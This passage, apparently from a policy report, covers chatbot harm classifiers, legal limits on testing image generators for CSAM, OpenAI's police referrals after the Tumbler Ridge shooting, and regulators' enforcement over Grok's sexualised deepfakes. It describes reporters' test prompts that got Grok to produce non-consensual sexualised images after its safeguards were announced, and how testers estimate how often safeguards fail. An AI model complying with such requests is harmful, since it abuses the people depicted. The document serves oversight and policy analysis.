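1,198,200,000 × 1% = 11,982,000 wrong flags

The classifier labels about 99% of users correctly, but only one in eight of its flags is correct. People who are not at risk outnumber those who are by more than 600 to one, so even a small error rate among people not at risk produces many wrong flags.

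Wrongly flagging only 1% of people is also harder than it sounds, because a classifier usually checks messages, not people. If someone sends 100 harmless messages a week and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages at random, it has a 63% chance of flagging that person at least once that week. To keep that weekly chance at 1%, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 10,000.

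The company can make the classifier stricter, so that it flags fewer people but misses more of those at risk. Or it can add a second check, such as a slower program that reads each flagged person's whole recent conversation. Suppose this program keeps 90% of the correct flags and only 5% of the wrong ones.

| | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
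| Original classifier | 1.71 million | 11.98 million | 90,000 | 12% |
| Stricter classifier (catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 1.44 million | 1.20 million | 360,000 | 55% |
| Original classifier and second check | 1.54 million | 0.60 million | 260,000 | 72% |

The second check removes most of the wrong flags, but it also removes the flags on 171,000 people who are at risk. The real improvement may be smaller if both programs make the same mistakes. For example, both might wrongly flag a novelist's suicide scene.

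Human reviewers could correct many of the remaining errors, but they could not review everything the original classifier flags. At two minutes per review, its 13.7 million weekly flags would occupy about 13,000 people working 35 hours a week. The second check would reduce that to about 2,000 people. It would also reduce the number of people not at risk whose conversations strangers would read, from 12 million to 600,000.

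Whether 12 million wrong flags are acceptable depends on what a flag triggers. If the chatbot only asks a gentle question or mentions a crisis line, most of those users will lose a few seconds, and the company should tolerate many wrong flags to miss fewer people. If it blocks the conversation, many users will lose a lawful and perhaps useful answer. If the company contacts a parent or the police, a wrong flag can do serious harm. A sensible system would respond mildly to the first flag and require a second check and a human decision before doing anything drastic.

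### Testing for CSAM without breaking the law

The Oxford researchers could run thousands of conversations because a bad reply to a fictional user is not a crime. Testing an image generator for CSAM is legally riskier, because the most direct test is to request an illegal image and see whether the safeguards block it. If they don't, the tester has made CSAM. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues explain that German law punishes generating and possessing CSAM as well as distributing it. British law also prohibits making and possessing it. Testers can't safely assume that wanting to protect children is a defence.

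Developers therefore rely on indirect tests. They can search the training data for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), check whether the model produces any nudity at all, or have an organisation that may lawfully hold CSAM test the developer's classifier on it. These tests reveal some weaknesses, but they can't show how often the complete product would produce an illegal image.

In November 2025, the UK government announced an amendment to the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The amendment would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce CSAM. Testers could also check safeguards against extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The government said experts would help design rules to stop illegal material from leaking and to protect testers' well-being.

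The NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the plan but said testing should be compulsory. There is a good argument for this, because a developer that suspects its model is unsafe has a reason to avoid testing it. However, compulsory testing would be difficult for small developers, few of which could store such images securely or support the staff who have to look at them. They could instead send their models to an authorised organisation for testing.

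A British authorisation would not necessarily protect a company that runs the tests in another country. Open-weight models would have to be tested before release.

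## When must a company report a private conversation to the police?

Companies rarely have to report private conversations to the police under the laws in force in December 2026. The United States and the United Kingdom require online services to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that they find. The European Union requires some services to report suspected threats to life, though that rule may not cover chatbots. Otherwise, an AI company mostly decides when to call the police about a user. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a Canadian teenager over violent conversations with ChatGPT but did not tell the police, and eight months later she killed eight people.

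### The Tumbler Ridge case

Jesse Van Rootselaar lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged her account over conversations describing gun violence scenarios, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic. Employees reviewed whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned her for breaking the rules. But O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that they "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's threshold for a police referral.

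On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, shot her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, and then herself, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. About 25 other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the Canadian police after the attack. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, despite having a system to catch banned users who returned.

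Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the decision in June was reasonable. The description of the conversations would fit either a user planning an attack on her school or one writing a violent story. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI refused to share the chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring users to police. O'Leary wrote that a user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before the company considers a referral, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account. It also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police and to get better at detecting returning users.

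In a letter written 16 days after the attack, O'Leary said the work with experts had begun several months earlier. If the new criteria were in use before the attack, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had banned for violence, and might have found Van Rootselaar's in time.

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits that month, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September, The New York Times (2026) reports. British Columbia and the local school board sued in California on 21 September. Their case centres on a duty to warn the police. No court has ever applied that duty to an AI company, according to Sharma (2026) in *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

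### Detecting, intervening and reporting

Arguments about the case often confuse three separate duties. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is going to stab his brother. A duty to detect would require the company to notice the threat. A duty to intervene would require it to act on the conversation or the account, for example by trying to calm him down, directing him to a crisis line or banning him. A duty to report would require it to tell someone outside the company, usually the police.

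In June 2025, OpenAI detected the danger and banned the user, but did not report it to the police. A stricter duty to detect would therefore have made no difference that month, though it might have exposed the second account sooner. The ban was a weak intervention because a banned user can open another account or switch to another chatbot, and the company can no longer see what she is planning.

On 30 October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone keeps fixating on hurting another person, and will give under-18s less practical information about weapons (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). These measures may make an attack harder to plan, but they do not alert anyone who could stop it.

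A duty to report only what a company already knows gives the company a reason not to look. The law can also shape what companies look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and, because of its legal obligations, child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

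### What the law requires now

US federal law requires an online service that knows of apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearing house. A large company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time. The law does not require companies to search for the material. One reason is that courts might treat a compelled search as a government search, which normally requires a warrant under the Constitution.

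OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* explains that NCMEC reviews each report and passes it to the police. According to its *Trust & transparency* page, OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. The number of users involved is probably smaller, because several reports can concern the same person or image.

The UK's Online Safety Act similarly requires social networks and search engines to report the material to the National Crime Agency unless they have already reported it elsewhere. A standalone chatbot outside the Act has no such duty unless ministers use their new powers to create one.

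These laws are a poor model for threats of violence, because a reviewer who reads a threat has to predict what a stranger will do. A CSAM image is itself evidence of a crime, so a reviewer only has to compare it with a legal definition.

The EU comes closest to a general reporting duty. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a company that stores users' content must promptly inform the authorities when it learns of anything that makes it suspect a past, present or likely crime threatening someone's life or safety. That is a much lower threshold than the "imminent and credible risk" OpenAI looks for. It is unsettled whether Article 18 applies to the messages people type to a chatbot, but if it does, OpenAI's threshold may be too high to comply with it.

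Canada's Bill C-34 would require companies to interrupt conversations in a crisis, but not to report them to the police. So if the bill had been law in June 2025, OpenAI could have complied without reporting Van Rootselaar. Canadian privacy law already allows a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but does not require it to.

| Rule | Must the company look? | Must it intervene? | Must it tell anyone? |
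|---|---|---|---|
| US law on CSAM | No | Not under this law | Yes, NCMEC |
| UK Online Safety Act on CSAM | Yes, as part of reducing illegal content | Yes, by removing it | Yes, the National Crime Agency |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | No | Not under this article | Yes, if it suspects a crime that threatens life or safety |
| Canada's Bill C-34 | Not expressly, but it cannot interrupt what it has not noticed | Yes | No |

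### *Tarasoff* and the duty to protect

The best-known precedent for breaking a confidence to prevent violence comes from therapy. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff, who had rejected him. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he was rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her.

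Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they recognise, or by the standards of their profession should recognise, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else. This may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The case is an awkward precedent for a duty to tell the police, because the psychologist did tell them and it was not enough.

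California later limited the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn anyone because he had not threatened an identifiable person. A 1985 statute similarly limits therapists' liability to serious threats against a "reasonably identifiable" victim.

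That limit could matter in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. A user who threatens to shoot her half-brother has identified a victim, while one who fantasises about shooting people at a school may not have. OpenAI's current policy does not require a target, so it covers some threats that a California therapist would not be liable for failing to act on.

### Is a chatbot company like a therapist?

Courts do not usually hold people responsible for failing to stop someone else's crime. *Tarasoff* made an exception because a therapist has a special relationship with a patient. A therapist may have a few dozen patients, is trained to assess them, and can ask follow-up questions or see them again. OpenAI, by contrast, has about 1.2 billion weekly users. Its reviewers never meet them, may not know their real names, and often cannot tell a threat from a scene in a novel. Because so few users are dangerous,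 even an accurate classifier mostly flags harmless people.

The comparison with a therapist is much stronger once an employee has reviewed a particular user's account. By then the company is dealing with one person and has that person's exact words, which a therapist usually has to reconstruct from notes and memory. In Van Rootselaar's case, staff had considered whether to call the police. A company that sees millions of strangers can't reasonably be expected to notice every threat, but that is a poor excuse for ignoring one that its own reviewers find credible.

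A reporting duty should therefore start when a human reviewer finds a credible danger. Companies could avoid such a duty by reviewing fewer accounts, so the law would also have to require them to review serious flags. The court in *Tarasoff* dealt with the equivalent problem by holding therapists to what a competent therapist should have concluded. Chatbot reviewers have no established profession to set that standard, and developing one would take time.

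Therapists, unlike AI companies, are also bound by strict confidentiality rules, and their duty to protect is an exception to those rules. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* explains that conversations with a chatbot can feel just as private but lack comparable legal protection. Extending the *Tarasoff* duty to AI companies without similar confidentiality rules would expose users to being reported without giving them the privacy protections that therapy patients have.

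### How often OpenAI calls the police

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software flags an account, and trained reviewers read the conversation in context. They send the most serious cases for a deeper investigation that includes scoring the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

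OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals from July to September 2026, about one for every six million weekly users. It says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. But as Rijo points out, it did not say how many led to arrests, which countries they went to or how the total compares with earlier quarters.

OpenAI refers users to the police more often than the authorities send it emergency requests for user data. It received 28 of these requests in the first half of 2026. In the previous six months it received ten and disclosed data in response to one, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*.

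In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted the places she visited and planned to wait for her in a gym car park. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted the local police. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to the Korean report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). He had claimed to own several guns, but his lawyer said he had none.

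A Brazilian case is less clear. After a referral, the authorities held a 36-year-old farmer for 54 days over conversations about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. They released him in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a great deal, because they could show whether a line such as "Then I would shoot him" answered a question about the man's plans or a request for the next line of a story.

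According to a Florida arrest report, Anthropic's systems flagged a woman's alleged threats against a sheriff's office in her conversations with Claude, and a human review then followed. Anthropic has not confirmed this, Tech Times UK reports in *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026).

### Should reporting be compulsory?

The main argument for a legal duty is that the company may be the only one that knows about the danger. The police can also check things the company cannot, such as whether the user owns a gun or has threatened the same person before. A company that calls the police voluntarily risks angering its customers, but it usually suffers none of the harm from an attack if it stays silent. OpenAI has admitted that it would now report Van Rootselaar's account, which suggests that its old threshold was too high, though that is easier to see after a shooting.

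The most common objection is about privacy. Few users will ever be reported to the police, but a company has to scan everyone's conversations to find them. OpenAI says it limits what its reviewers can see and binds them to confidentiality. But *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked documents showing that workers also read ChatGPT prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models rather than for safety.

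Users have already lost some privacy to the company, but a legal duty to report would go further by involving the state. The Department of Justice Canada lists the constitutional protection against unreasonable search among the rights that Bill C-34 engages, although the bill does not require anyone to tell the police. A law that required companies to scan conversations and report what they found would be harder to justify.

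Wrongful police visits are another risk. Sending armed officers to someone in a mental health crisis can make things worse, and even a polite visit may frighten someone who was only writing fiction. No published study appears to have measured how often chatbot referrals lead police to harmless people. The risk would grow quickly if the threshold for reporting were lowered. If OpenAI reported one in every 100,000 weekly users each quarter, the police would receive 12,000 reports instead of about 200, and most of the extra reports would probably concern people who were never going to hurt anyone.

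The third worry is that people in distress will stop talking. There seems to be no direct evidence of this for chatbots, but there is some for therapy. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that introduced duties like the one in *Tarasoff* at different times. He estimated that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by 5%, perhaps because some patients avoided treatment or some therapists avoided asking about violence. This is one study, and other differences between the states might explain part of the result. Losing conversations with chatbots may also do less harm than losing therapy, because chatbots are not a proven treatment for violent thoughts.

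The worry is greatest for suicidal users, who may need to talk and usually threaten nobody else. OpenAI's earlier policy, set out in *Helping people when they need it most*, was to direct them to crisis lines and refer only threats against other people to the police. The company now also notifies parents in rare cases when a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress. In April it announced that adults would be able to name a trusted contact. A friend or parent is often a better person to alert than a police officer, unless they are contributing to the user's distress.

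These objections support a narrow duty rather than none. A law could require a company to report when a trained reviewer finds a credible and serious danger to another person, and leave suicide risk to crisis services and trusted contacts. The duty should apply even if the user hasn't named a victim or a date, because requiring those details would repeat the mistake of June 2025. The company should have to send both sides of the relevant conversation so the police can see what the user was responding to.

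Companies should also publish how many people they report and, with help from the police, how many turned out to be dangerous. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with updates every six months. It has promised data on how well its safeguards work but has not committed to publishing the number of referrals by country.

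## What happens when regulators enforce these duties?

Regulators have often got AI companies to change a product or leave a country, but they have collected little money and reached few decisions. The biggest case began in the winter of 2025–26, when people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to digitally undress real women and children in photographs. X restricted the tool by mid-January. By early December 2026, neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had ruled whether X had broken the law.

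### What Grok did

In late 2025, a user could reply to somebody's photograph on X, ask Grok's account to put the person in a transparent bikini, and get the picture back in the same public thread. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes images that showed children undressed and in sexualised positions, and sometimes being physically hurt. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists celebrities and politicians among the people depicted, and says the images were usually made from ordinary photos posted online.

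Nudification apps had existed for years, but a user had to find one and often pay for it. Grok's tool was free at first, millions of people already had it, and the results appeared where the victim and her friends could see them.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected about 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January. Just over half showed people in minimal clothing, and about four in five of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of all the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, according to the software that classified them.

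The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 of children. The second figure comes from roughly 100 images in the sample:

100 / 20,000 × 4,600,000 = 23,000

With so few images, the total could be between about 19,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone. The group also counted swimwear and underwear as sexualised, so some of the images would have been legal. Vergnolle's statement that Grok produced "at least 23,000" CSAM images is therefore too strong. However, both groups looked only at public posts, so any images people made privately or in the separate Grok app would add to the total.

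### The first weeks

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave the company four days to explain what it was doing to protect British users (Ofcom, 2026). Jaruszewski (2026) reported in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* that Grok was still producing sexualised deepfakes on 7 January. On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tool on the network to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of images but made the ability to create abusive ones a paid feature.

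Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised safeguards.

Australia's eSafety Commissioner asked X for an explanation and assessed complaints one by one. It handled the images of adults under its image-based abuse scheme. The images of children it had reviewed by early January did not meet the legal threshold for the most serious category of child abuse material. The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok and opened an investigation on 26 January. California and the UK's data protection regulator also opened inquiries, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

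All this pressure arrived within a few weeks, so nobody can say which part made X change its position. The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks were the fastest official sanctions, and they did not require a finding that X had broken a safety duty. But they also cut off everyone who used Grok for something harmless. Governments that can block a service in a day can also do it for worse reasons.

### Ofcom's investigation of X

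Ofcom opened an investigation into whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content, including before making significant changes to the service, and whether it had taken proper steps to prevent such content and remove it quickly. The investigation also covered whether X kept children away from pornography. In the week after opening the case, Ofcom sent X legally binding demands for information.

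Ofcom said on 3 February that it could not investigate illegal images made in the standalone Grok app because of the gap in the Online Safety Act. It was still considering whether xAI, which makes Grok, had broken the age-check rules for pornography. It does not appear to have opened a case on that.

The next substantial update to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) came on 14 October. Ofcom had discovered that users who had not completed an age check could, in some circumstances, still see pornography on X. The fault was not directly connected to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it after Ofcom complained. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about duties to protect children, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content.

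Narrowing the case was sensible, since the illegal images were the reason for opening it. But X corrected its fault only after the regulator found it and faced no penalty, so other companies may conclude that they can wait for the regulator to point out a fault before they fix it.

Ofcom must still decide whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, send X a provisional decision and consider X's reply before it makes a final decision and sets any fine. It promised another update before the end of the year. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs that one reason for the delay was that Ofcom did not know what Grok had done until the investigation began.

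### The European case

The Commission's case depends partly on the three annual risk reports that X has written under the Digital Services Act. Vergnolle found that X did not mention Grok as a risk in any of them, and that in one it called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a related system, and that the Commission should now say so clearly. Otherwise, a platform could avoid scrutiny of its riskiest feature by leaving it out of the report.

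She also asks whether the EU needed its new nudification ban when it had not yet enforced its existing law. Her criticism of the delay is fair, but the ban also covers image generators unconnected to any social network.

### Nudification sites and companion apps

Ofcom has completed one case against an AI nudification site. In May 2025 it opened an investigation into Itai Tech, which ran Undress.cc (Ofcom, *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply*, 2025). The company ignored a formal demand for information in June and answered only after Ofcom provisionally ruled against it in September. In November, Ofcom fined it £50,000 for having no effective age checks and £5,000 for the late answer. Itai Tech paid, blocked UK visitors, and had applied to be removed from the UK company register, according to BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks*.

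The case took a little over six months and drove the site out of the country, which is a good result. But the case was about protecting children who might visit the site, and Ofcom made no finding about the women in the pictures.

Australia got a similar result without a fine. In September 2025, eSafety formally warned a British company whose nudification services had about 100,000 Australian visitors a month. Some of those visitors had used the services on schoolchildren. The company withdrew from Australia in November. In October 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered ClothOff, a nudification app registered in the British Virgin Islands, to stop processing Italians' data.

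Regulators have taken less enforcement action against companion apps. The same Italian authority fined Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million in 2025 for breaches of privacy law, including its lack of age checks. In October 2025, eSafety required four companion chatbot companies, including Character.AI, to explain how they protected children.

In Britain, Ofcom has been investigating Novi's age checks on the site Joi.com since January. The case also covers whether Novi kept a written assessment of children's access, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026). Ofcom does not appear to have announced a decision. Nearly 6.5 million people a month used the service worldwide in late 2025, according to SCL, so British users were at most 5% of the total, and Novi could block the UK and keep nearly all its business.

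Regulators brought these cases under rules about age checks, personal data and paperwork, and did not decide whether a chatbot had manipulated a user or encouraged someone to hurt themselves.

### Companies with nothing to seize

Ofcom's enforcement against other websites gives some idea of what a chatbot operator outside the UK could expect. Only the first service in this table is an AI tool.

| Service | Fine | Paid? | What the operator did |
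|---|---|---|---|
| Undress.cc | £55,000 | Yes | Blocked UK users |
| First Time Videos, a pornography company | £80,000 | Yes | Blocked UK users |
| AVS Group, with 18 pornography sites | £1.05 million | Not when Ofcom last reported | Introduced age checks on all 18 |
| An unnamed suicide forum | £950,000 | Apparently not | Blocked most UK users |

*Adult sites brazenly 'ignore' Ofcom fines* (Hoddinott and Storey) reports that early in 2026 only one of six fined companies, Itai Tech, had paid. *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a record of developments by the law firm Reed Smith, adds a payment by First Time Videos in September. In October, Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs that companies had paid two of eleven fines. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report from the political website Guido Fawkes that, among the sites with the nine unpaid fines, four had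 blocked the UK and three were running unchanged.

If those are the two fines in the table, Ofcom had collected £135,000. By the end of June, it had imposed £6.1 million in fines on nine companies that were based abroad or did not say where they were based, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026).

Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* (2026) explains why fines can be hard to collect. If a company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can get a court judgment for the debt and send bailiffs to seize them. If it has none, Ofcom has to find assets or people in another country and hope that a court there will recognise the British judgment. Some operators deliberately register where they have to disclose very little. According to Mondaq, for example, AVS uses an address in Belize shared by many other companies that have no offices there.

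Unpaid fines matter less if the operator obeys the law anyway, as AVS eventually did. Suzanne Cater, Ofcom's director of enforcement, said that Ofcom judges its success by such changes, not by the money. That is the right measure for children's safety, but fines will not deter other companies if they don't expect to pay them.

### Blocking orders

When a fine doesn't work, Ofcom can ask a court under the *Online Safety Act 2023* for an order that cuts the service off from payment companies or advertisers. It can ask for an order that makes internet providers block the service only if the first kind has failed or would probably be insufficient.

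Ofcom does not appear to have obtained either kind of order. It came closest with the suicide forum. In May 2026, it fined the forum and gave it ten working days to comply before Ofcom would apply to have it blocked, according to MLex. The forum had earlier tried and failed to block British visitors. By July it had blocked most of them, and Ofcom said it could take no further legal action, although people could still reach the forum with a VPN, which disguises a user's location (Bennett (2026), in *Ofcom says no further legal action after forum geoblock*).

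The threat worked to some extent without Ofcom carrying it out. But a determined user can get around the forum's own block, and could get around a chatbot's too. Ofcom also cannot have a site blocked just for failing to pay, because the court needs evidence that the site is still breaching its duties.

### American resistance

Many of the companies that Ofcom regulates are American, and some argue that British law does not bind them. RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026) describes the fines Ofcom has imposed on the message board 4chan, with short deadlines and daily penalties. The message board sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. The judge observed that 4chan has no operations abroad, so Ofcom would probably have to enforce any judgment in the United States, where 4chan could seek the protection of American courts.

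In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), 4chan's lawyer quotes the American judge's remark, which was not a ruling on whether a fine is enforceable. He also quotes Dawes telling MPs that, if foreign courts get in the way, at some point "we have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money". He calls Dawes's statement an admission of defeat, which goes too far. Dawes was talking about collecting fines, and Ofcom could still ask a British court to have a site blocked in Britain.

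The resistance is political too. Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would let Americans sue foreign regulators that target them. In December 2025, the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans it accused of promoting censorship. They included Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

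X is less able to resist enforcement than 4chan. Ofcom is investigating X's European company, which is based in Ireland, and the biggest technology companies usually have British assets that a court could seize. US pressure may still affect how large a fine European officials are willing to impose.

Private lawsuits in American courts avoid the problem of foreign orders. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI in January over fake sexual images of her. The company sued her in return, saying she had agreed to bring any case in Texas. Vergnolle notes that other claimants accuse xAI of training Grok on CSAM and omitting standard industry safeguards. None of these cases appears to have produced a verdict. Such lawsuits are also open mainly to people who can find a lawyer and are prepared to have the images discussed in court.

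### Proving what a private chatbot does

Grok's replies were unusually easy to investigate because they were public and researchers could collect them. Most chatbot replies are private and vary even when the prompt is the same.

Regulators can use test accounts to check whether safeguards work. In January, after X announced new safeguards, Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and colleagues to Grok and asked for sexualised versions, often saying that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, and with 29 of 43 in a second round later that month. The public Grok account had meanwhile become much more restrained, so a regulator that looked only at public posts would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

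Testers need many attempts to find rarer failures. Suppose a generator produces a forbidden picture on 2% of tries (an invented figure). The chance that 50 tries all look safe is:

0.98^50 ≈ 36%

A tester would need about 150 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Testing for CSAM is even more limited because the test itself could be a crime. Testers also have to use the same product as the public. When Ofcom researched AI and ordinary search, it sent its queries through connections meant for software developers, so Reed Smith points out that the results don't directly measure what children see.

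Regulators can instead make the company hand over its records, which show what happened to real users. Ofcom does this with information notices. In February, it used them to ask Meta, TikTok and X for detailed figures, including how many users had been exposed to harmful content, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). All three companies challenged the notices in court, raising nine legal issues, and the High Court rejected their challenge in October, according to Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026).

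That ruling also helps Ofcom with AI companies, because it will often need the same kind of figures from them. But if a chatbot company does not measure how often its safeguards fail, it will have no figure to provide in response to a notice, and Ofcom would need a sample of conversations or its own tests. French prosecutors have stronger powers, and in February they searched X's Paris offices as part of a criminal investigation that includes Grok.

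### Slow procedure

Ofcom took six months to reach a final decision on a small company that barely defended itself, but after nearly eleven months it had not issued even a provisional decision on X. The dispute over the information notices alone took eight months. The Commission opened an earlier case against X in December 2023, over matters such as its paid verification badges, and fined it €120 million two years later. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies only in July 2026.

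A final decision can therefore describe an AI product that no longer exists. Some of the delay comes from the company's right to answer the accusations, and a decision that skipped this step might be overturned on appeal. Resources also affect enforcement. Cheshire told MPs that Ofcom has about 450 people working on online safety, and that its head of legal was one of two people in court against 50 lawyers for Meta, TikTok and X.

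Ofcom gets its quickest results without opening a formal case. In April 2026, it told Mega that its file-sharing service Transfer.it was not doing enough about child sexual abuse material. By September, Mega had redone its risk assessment and introduced hash matching, and Ofcom took no further action. Ofcom has also approached 25 services it considers likely to spread intimate images, including AI-generated ones. Several agreed to use hash matching, and several others blocked British users. Ofcom opened investigations into two adult services in October.

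Informal pressure works best on companies that care about their reputation or their British customers. It also produces no ruling for other companies to learn from, and no regulator has yet published a decision on what a chatbot operator's duty to prevent illegal content requires.

### Operators that reappear under new names

A nudification site consists of software, often an open-weight model, a web address and a way to take payments. If a regulator fines the company running the site, its owners can dissolve the company and open the same site at another address. Itai Tech applied to leave the company register, which would have made a second fine harder to collect, but the application does not prove that its owners planned to reopen the site.

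Ofcom's first step is to find out who owns the site. In July 2026, it fined the operator of the website Fapello £30,000 for failing to comply with an information notice, and ordered it to give the full legal names of whoever controls the site, with a penalty of £200 for each day of further delay (Ofcom, 2026). An operator that has already ignored one notice may well ignore this order too, and £200 a day will not persuade an anonymous owner abroad to comply.

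Private claimants face the same obstacle. A teenager in New Jersey sued ClothOff in October 2025 over a fake nude image that a classmate had made of her when she was 14. Her lawyers, who believed that people in Belarus ran the app, were still trying to serve the court papers months later. A large company has more resources to pursue an operator. In June 2025, Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind the nudification app CrushAI, which had kept advertising on Facebook and Instagram after Meta removed its earlier ads.

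A site's suppliers are easier to find than its owner, and harder to replace. In 2025 the online publication Indicator examined 85 nudification sites and found that 62 used hosting or content delivery services from Amazon or Cloudflare, and 54 used Google's sign-in system. An owner can quickly register a new company name, but a new site will still need these services and a payment processor.

Ofcom has not yet used its power to seek an order against payment firms, so there is little record of such action. Voluntary action by payment firms has had some effect. In May 2025, the model-sharing site Civitai lost its card processor over sexual content, and within days it banned models that imitate real people. But users then moved those models to Hugging Face, and a nudification service that loses its card payments can ask for cryptocurrency instead. Having to pay in cryptocurrency would not stop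 the most determined customers, though it would probably put off a teenager acting on impulse.
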